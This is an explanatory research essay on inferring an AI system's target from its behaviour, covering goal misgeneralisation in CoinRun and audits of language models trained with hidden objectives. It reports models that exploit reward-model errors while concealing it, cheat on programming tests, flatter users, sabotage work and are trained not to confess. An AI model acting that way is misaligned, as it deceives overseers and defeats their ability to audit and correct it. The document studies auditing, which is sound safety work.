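For safety, the practical question is what the researcher can still predict. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the example, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. A second drug then brings every patient to that level. The problem is to predict which treatment the AI would now consider better.

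Even if the system learned the effects of both treatments perfectly during training, the researchers can't predict which one it will choose. The 40% contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the average advantage of treatment 1. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at the new level, so they could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The system's estimate of the average advantage could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, which could favor either treatment.

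This calculation assumes that the system pursues the recorded health marker. Bellot and colleagues then suppose that it has instead learned to pursue a measure of health that nobody records.

| What the researchers assume about the system's target | Possible advantage of treatment 1, as the system sees it |
|---|---|
| It is the recorded marker | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| When the marker indicates health, the target does too at least 90% of the time | −0.64 to 0.82 |
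| Nothing | −1 to 1 |

The last row covers every possible value, so the system's past behaviour doesn't help predict its choice in the new situation without an assumption that links the recorded marker to the real target. The assumption in the middle row needs to hold only in conditions the researchers have already observed, and in an easier case it might be enough to rule out a dangerous choice. But a researcher can't check a figure such as 90% against a target nobody has measured, so the figure has to come from another source, such as knowledge of how the developers trained the system.

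## Experiments on trained systems whose target was not on the list

The medical AI with an unrecorded target was hypothetical, but researchers have trained real systems with the same problem. Some experiments test whether a stand-in target predicts what a system does in new conditions. In others, investigators try to find a target that nobody has described to them. None of these studies used the algorithms of Kenton and colleagues, and apparently no published study has run them on a trained system. The results therefore show how much a missing variable matters in practice and how often investigators find one, but not how well the algorithms would perform.

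### An agent that went right instead of to the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, and it learned to do so reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

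Suppose an analyst's variable set contained only the agent's moves and whether it got the coin. In the training levels, everything the agent does fits the hypothesis that it wants the coin. Moving the coin might not change the analyst's mind, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. The analyst could take this for an agent that wants coins but isn't very good at reaching them in unfamiliar places.

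However, a program that just switched at random between three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. Recording the agent's position as well makes the mistake obvious. In one level, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

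Position is still ambiguous because the training levels always ended in a wall, so the agent might have learned either to move right or to find the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by building an end wall that the agent could walk through.

| Proposed target | Prediction when the coin moves | Prediction when the end wall is permeable |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
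| The wall | Goes to the end of the level | Stops at the wall |
| Moving right | Goes to the end of the level | Walks through the wall |
| What the agent did | Usually went to the end of the level | Walked through all 114 times it reached the wall |

"Coin" predicted the agent's behaviour perfectly during training but poorly afterwards, so it is a substituted target of the kind described earlier. "Moving right" predicted the agent's behaviour in two conditions that were absent from training. It might fail in a third, since other features of the training levels may also have coincided with moving right.

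The agent was an actor-critic system whose actor and critic had learned different things. The critic's ratings were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and they peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. Whether a coin was visible had no discernible effect on them. The proof that a single reward-maximising agent accurately models such a system assumes that the critic rates actions correctly, which is not true here once the coin moves.

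### What the 2022 definitions would say about CoinRun

Even with position on the list of variables, Kenton and colleagues' algorithms would have required tests of the training process rather than the frozen policy.

Langosco and colleagues in effect changed one of the mechanisms of the training process when they retrained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Even when only 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin, the resulting agents were far better at going for it. The training process therefore responds to where the coins are. It would presumably stop responding if the agent's actions couldn't affect whether it got the coin. If so, the algorithms would label getting the coin as the utility.

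This prediction is correct for the training process, which favours policies that get coins, but wrong for the policy produced by training on the original levels. That policy's target shows up only when someone moves the coin after training, and the 2022 method doesn't use such object-level interventions to find goals. Adding the missing variable to the list would therefore fix only one of the two problems in CoinRun, because the policy's target would still differ from that of the training process.

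### Later work on the same agents

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which Kenton co-wrote, Shah, Varma and colleagues got the same result with the original levels. They also found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level went for coins anywhere in it. So training doesn't have to cover all the conditions an agent will meet, as long as it breaks the link between the coin and the end of the level. How widely the reward must be spread to do this varies. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on location.

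*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a causal definition of intention to these agents, based on whether an agent would change its behaviour if it were guaranteed a certain outcome anyway. The agent from the original levels doesn't change course when the coin is guaranteed, so it didn't intend to get the coin, whereas an agent trained with coins in varied places does change course and therefore did intend to get it. This test resembles the cutting tests in the 2022 method. Like them, it evaluates an outcome that somebody has proposed, so it can rule out the coin but can't identify which outcome to test next.

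Looking inside the agent's network might reveal its target. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand over to an expert. One program took the game's image as input, and the other took only the agent's internal representation of it.

| What the program saw | Requests for help with the coin present | Requests for help with the coin absent |
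|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The program that saw the image had learned to ask for help based on the coin. The other program seemed to ask near ledges, wherever the coin was. Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since ledges were a good cue and the second program may not have needed the coin. But if they are right, variables taken from the agent's network would leave out the coin, which the designers cared about, while variables taken from the designers' description might include only the coin.

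Some targets are hard to turn into a variable even after people have watched the agent pursue them. In another game by Langosco and colleagues, an agent opens chests with keys and gets a reward for each chest. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It was sometimes distracted by the pictures of keys in its inventory. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that the mistaken goal in this game was difficult to define, and uses the average number of keys the agent carries instead.

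### A program that proposed its own candidates

In most of these experiments, the researchers thought of the alternative target themselves and then built levels to test it. Even the formal definition of goal misgeneralisation in Langosco and colleagues' paper starts from a range of possible reward functions. In their small grid example, the range contains one reward function for each square the agent can reach. They admit that choosing such a range is generally hard.

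Armstrong and colleagues tried to automate the step. Their program learned from the rewards in the original levels, then recorded the start of 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any information about rewards there. It produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical image for each. An agent retrained on the chosen candidate got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two, which required no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

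This is encouraging, because nobody had to list "coin" and "right-hand end" in advance. But the algorithm is proprietary, and its developers evaluated it themselves, on a single game. It also needed levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end, because otherwise nothing in the images could have distinguished the two candidate targets.

### Audits for a hidden objective

A language model could have far more possible targets than a video game character. Researchers study how well people can identify a model's target by training it to pursue a hidden objective and asking investigators to discover it.

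Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model on documents about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and hide that it was doing so. The model came to give whatever answers it believed reward models would score highly, including answers its own training had never rewarded.

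Four teams investigated the model, and three found its objective. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it text and read the replies. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. This suggests that such access matters a great deal, although one unsuccessful team isn't much evidence.

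In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to an AI investigator with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. This suggests that the evidence was often available but that a single investigator considered too few explanations for it.

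*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours between them. One model flatters users, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The researchers trained all the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

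| Tool given to the investigator in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI supplying varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

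The three best tools don't involve looking inside the model. Tools that do look inside helped with some models, especially those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, these tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. Making a model "more honest" hurt the investigation because the altered models often admitted to misconduct they hadn't committed, which gave the investigator false leads. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), likewise reports that activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, gave investigating agents no clear gains.

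Later audits also give mixed results. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, pressed AuditBench models to disclose their goals and showed an auditor three of the answers. The auditor named at least the topic of the hidden behaviour 38% of the time.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 models that give biased medical answers. Some favour low doses for Asian patients, others aggressive treatment for young patients, and others a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. The auditor saw ten biased answers and could then question the model. It recovered the racial bias most successfully and the age bias least. When it had no access to internals, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, and so more or less named the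 missing variable.

### How an audit resembles variable discovery

One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An analyst might record the topic of each request, the quality of the work and the tone of the reply, but none of these would explain the behaviour, because it depends on the user's employer. The investigators' task is therefore similar to looking for a missing variable.

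The investigator rarely found the behaviour by chatting with the model. But when it had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then made the same kinds of request while posing as users from different AI companies, and compared the answers. The investigator succeeded in 15 or 14 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

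The investigator first gets a candidate variable from something the model produces, then intervenes on it. The intervention resembles the leave-one-out procedure in Algorithm 1, but the investigator holds everything else fixed less strictly. The 2022 method has no counterpart to the first step. Other audits get their candidates from other sources. For a model biased against AI regulation, an autoencoder found features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the success rate rose from 1 attempt in 16 to 8 in 16.

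Audits usually fail at the first step. In the model that cheats at programming problems, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Summaries of another model's conversations directly described its growing enthusiasm, but investigators mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but generating the right one from a large space is hard.

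In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) removed the need to generate variables. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts. Each model's hidden rule uses between one and four of these facts. An investigator sees ten decisions and has to predict the rest. If a model has learned to explain its rule truthfully, asking for the explanation works at least as well as any tool that inspects the model's internals. If it gives no explanation or a false one, the best of these tools add 3 to 5 percentage points of accuracy, and most of the others add nothing reliable. So even with a complete list of variables, current tools are only modestly useful for finding the relevant ones.

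An audit also doesn't establish whether a system values something for its own sake, which is what the 2022 algorithms are for. Many of the planted behaviours aren't goals in that sense. A model that always flatters, for example, may have no further target. The objective in the game by Marks and colleagues is closer to a goal, because a single variable, the score that the model expects from a reward model, explains many habits that otherwise look unrelated. An investigator who only listed the habits would have described the model accurately but missed what connected them.

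### Why planted targets may be easier to find

Investigators in most of these games know there is something to find. When an investigator has ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones, a success rate of 35.5% doesn't mean that the investigator would have reported the right behaviour with any confidence. Anthropic used a stricter design in a blind audit of five models. Three had learned to sabotage work and two were harmless, and a human auditor working with an AI agent had to predict which were which. This design makes false alarms possible, but it tests whether an auditor can detect a saboteur, which is easier than identifying an unknown goal.

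A planted target also has a description that somebody wrote before training began, and the judge in AuditBench compares the investigator's guesses with it. A target that arises by accident has no such description, and the example of the agent that collected useless keys suggests that writing one afterwards can be difficult.

About half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents that describe it. The best way of auditing these was to have the model continue raw text, which had success rates above 80%, probably because the model reproduces something like the documents. Models that learned from example conversations were harder to audit. For those with the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. The CoinRun agent learned to go right without any text mentioning it, so a model that picked up its goal in a similar way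 would probably be closer to the models trained on conversations.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested more directly whether it matters how a quirk is planted. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. How easily tools could read the quirk from a model's internals still varied greatly with the method. Mixing the quirk into part of the model's original training, which is more like how an unintended quirk would arise, often made it harder to read than adding it at the end. The success rates of audits that rely on internals may therefore overstate how well such audits would find targets that nobody planted.
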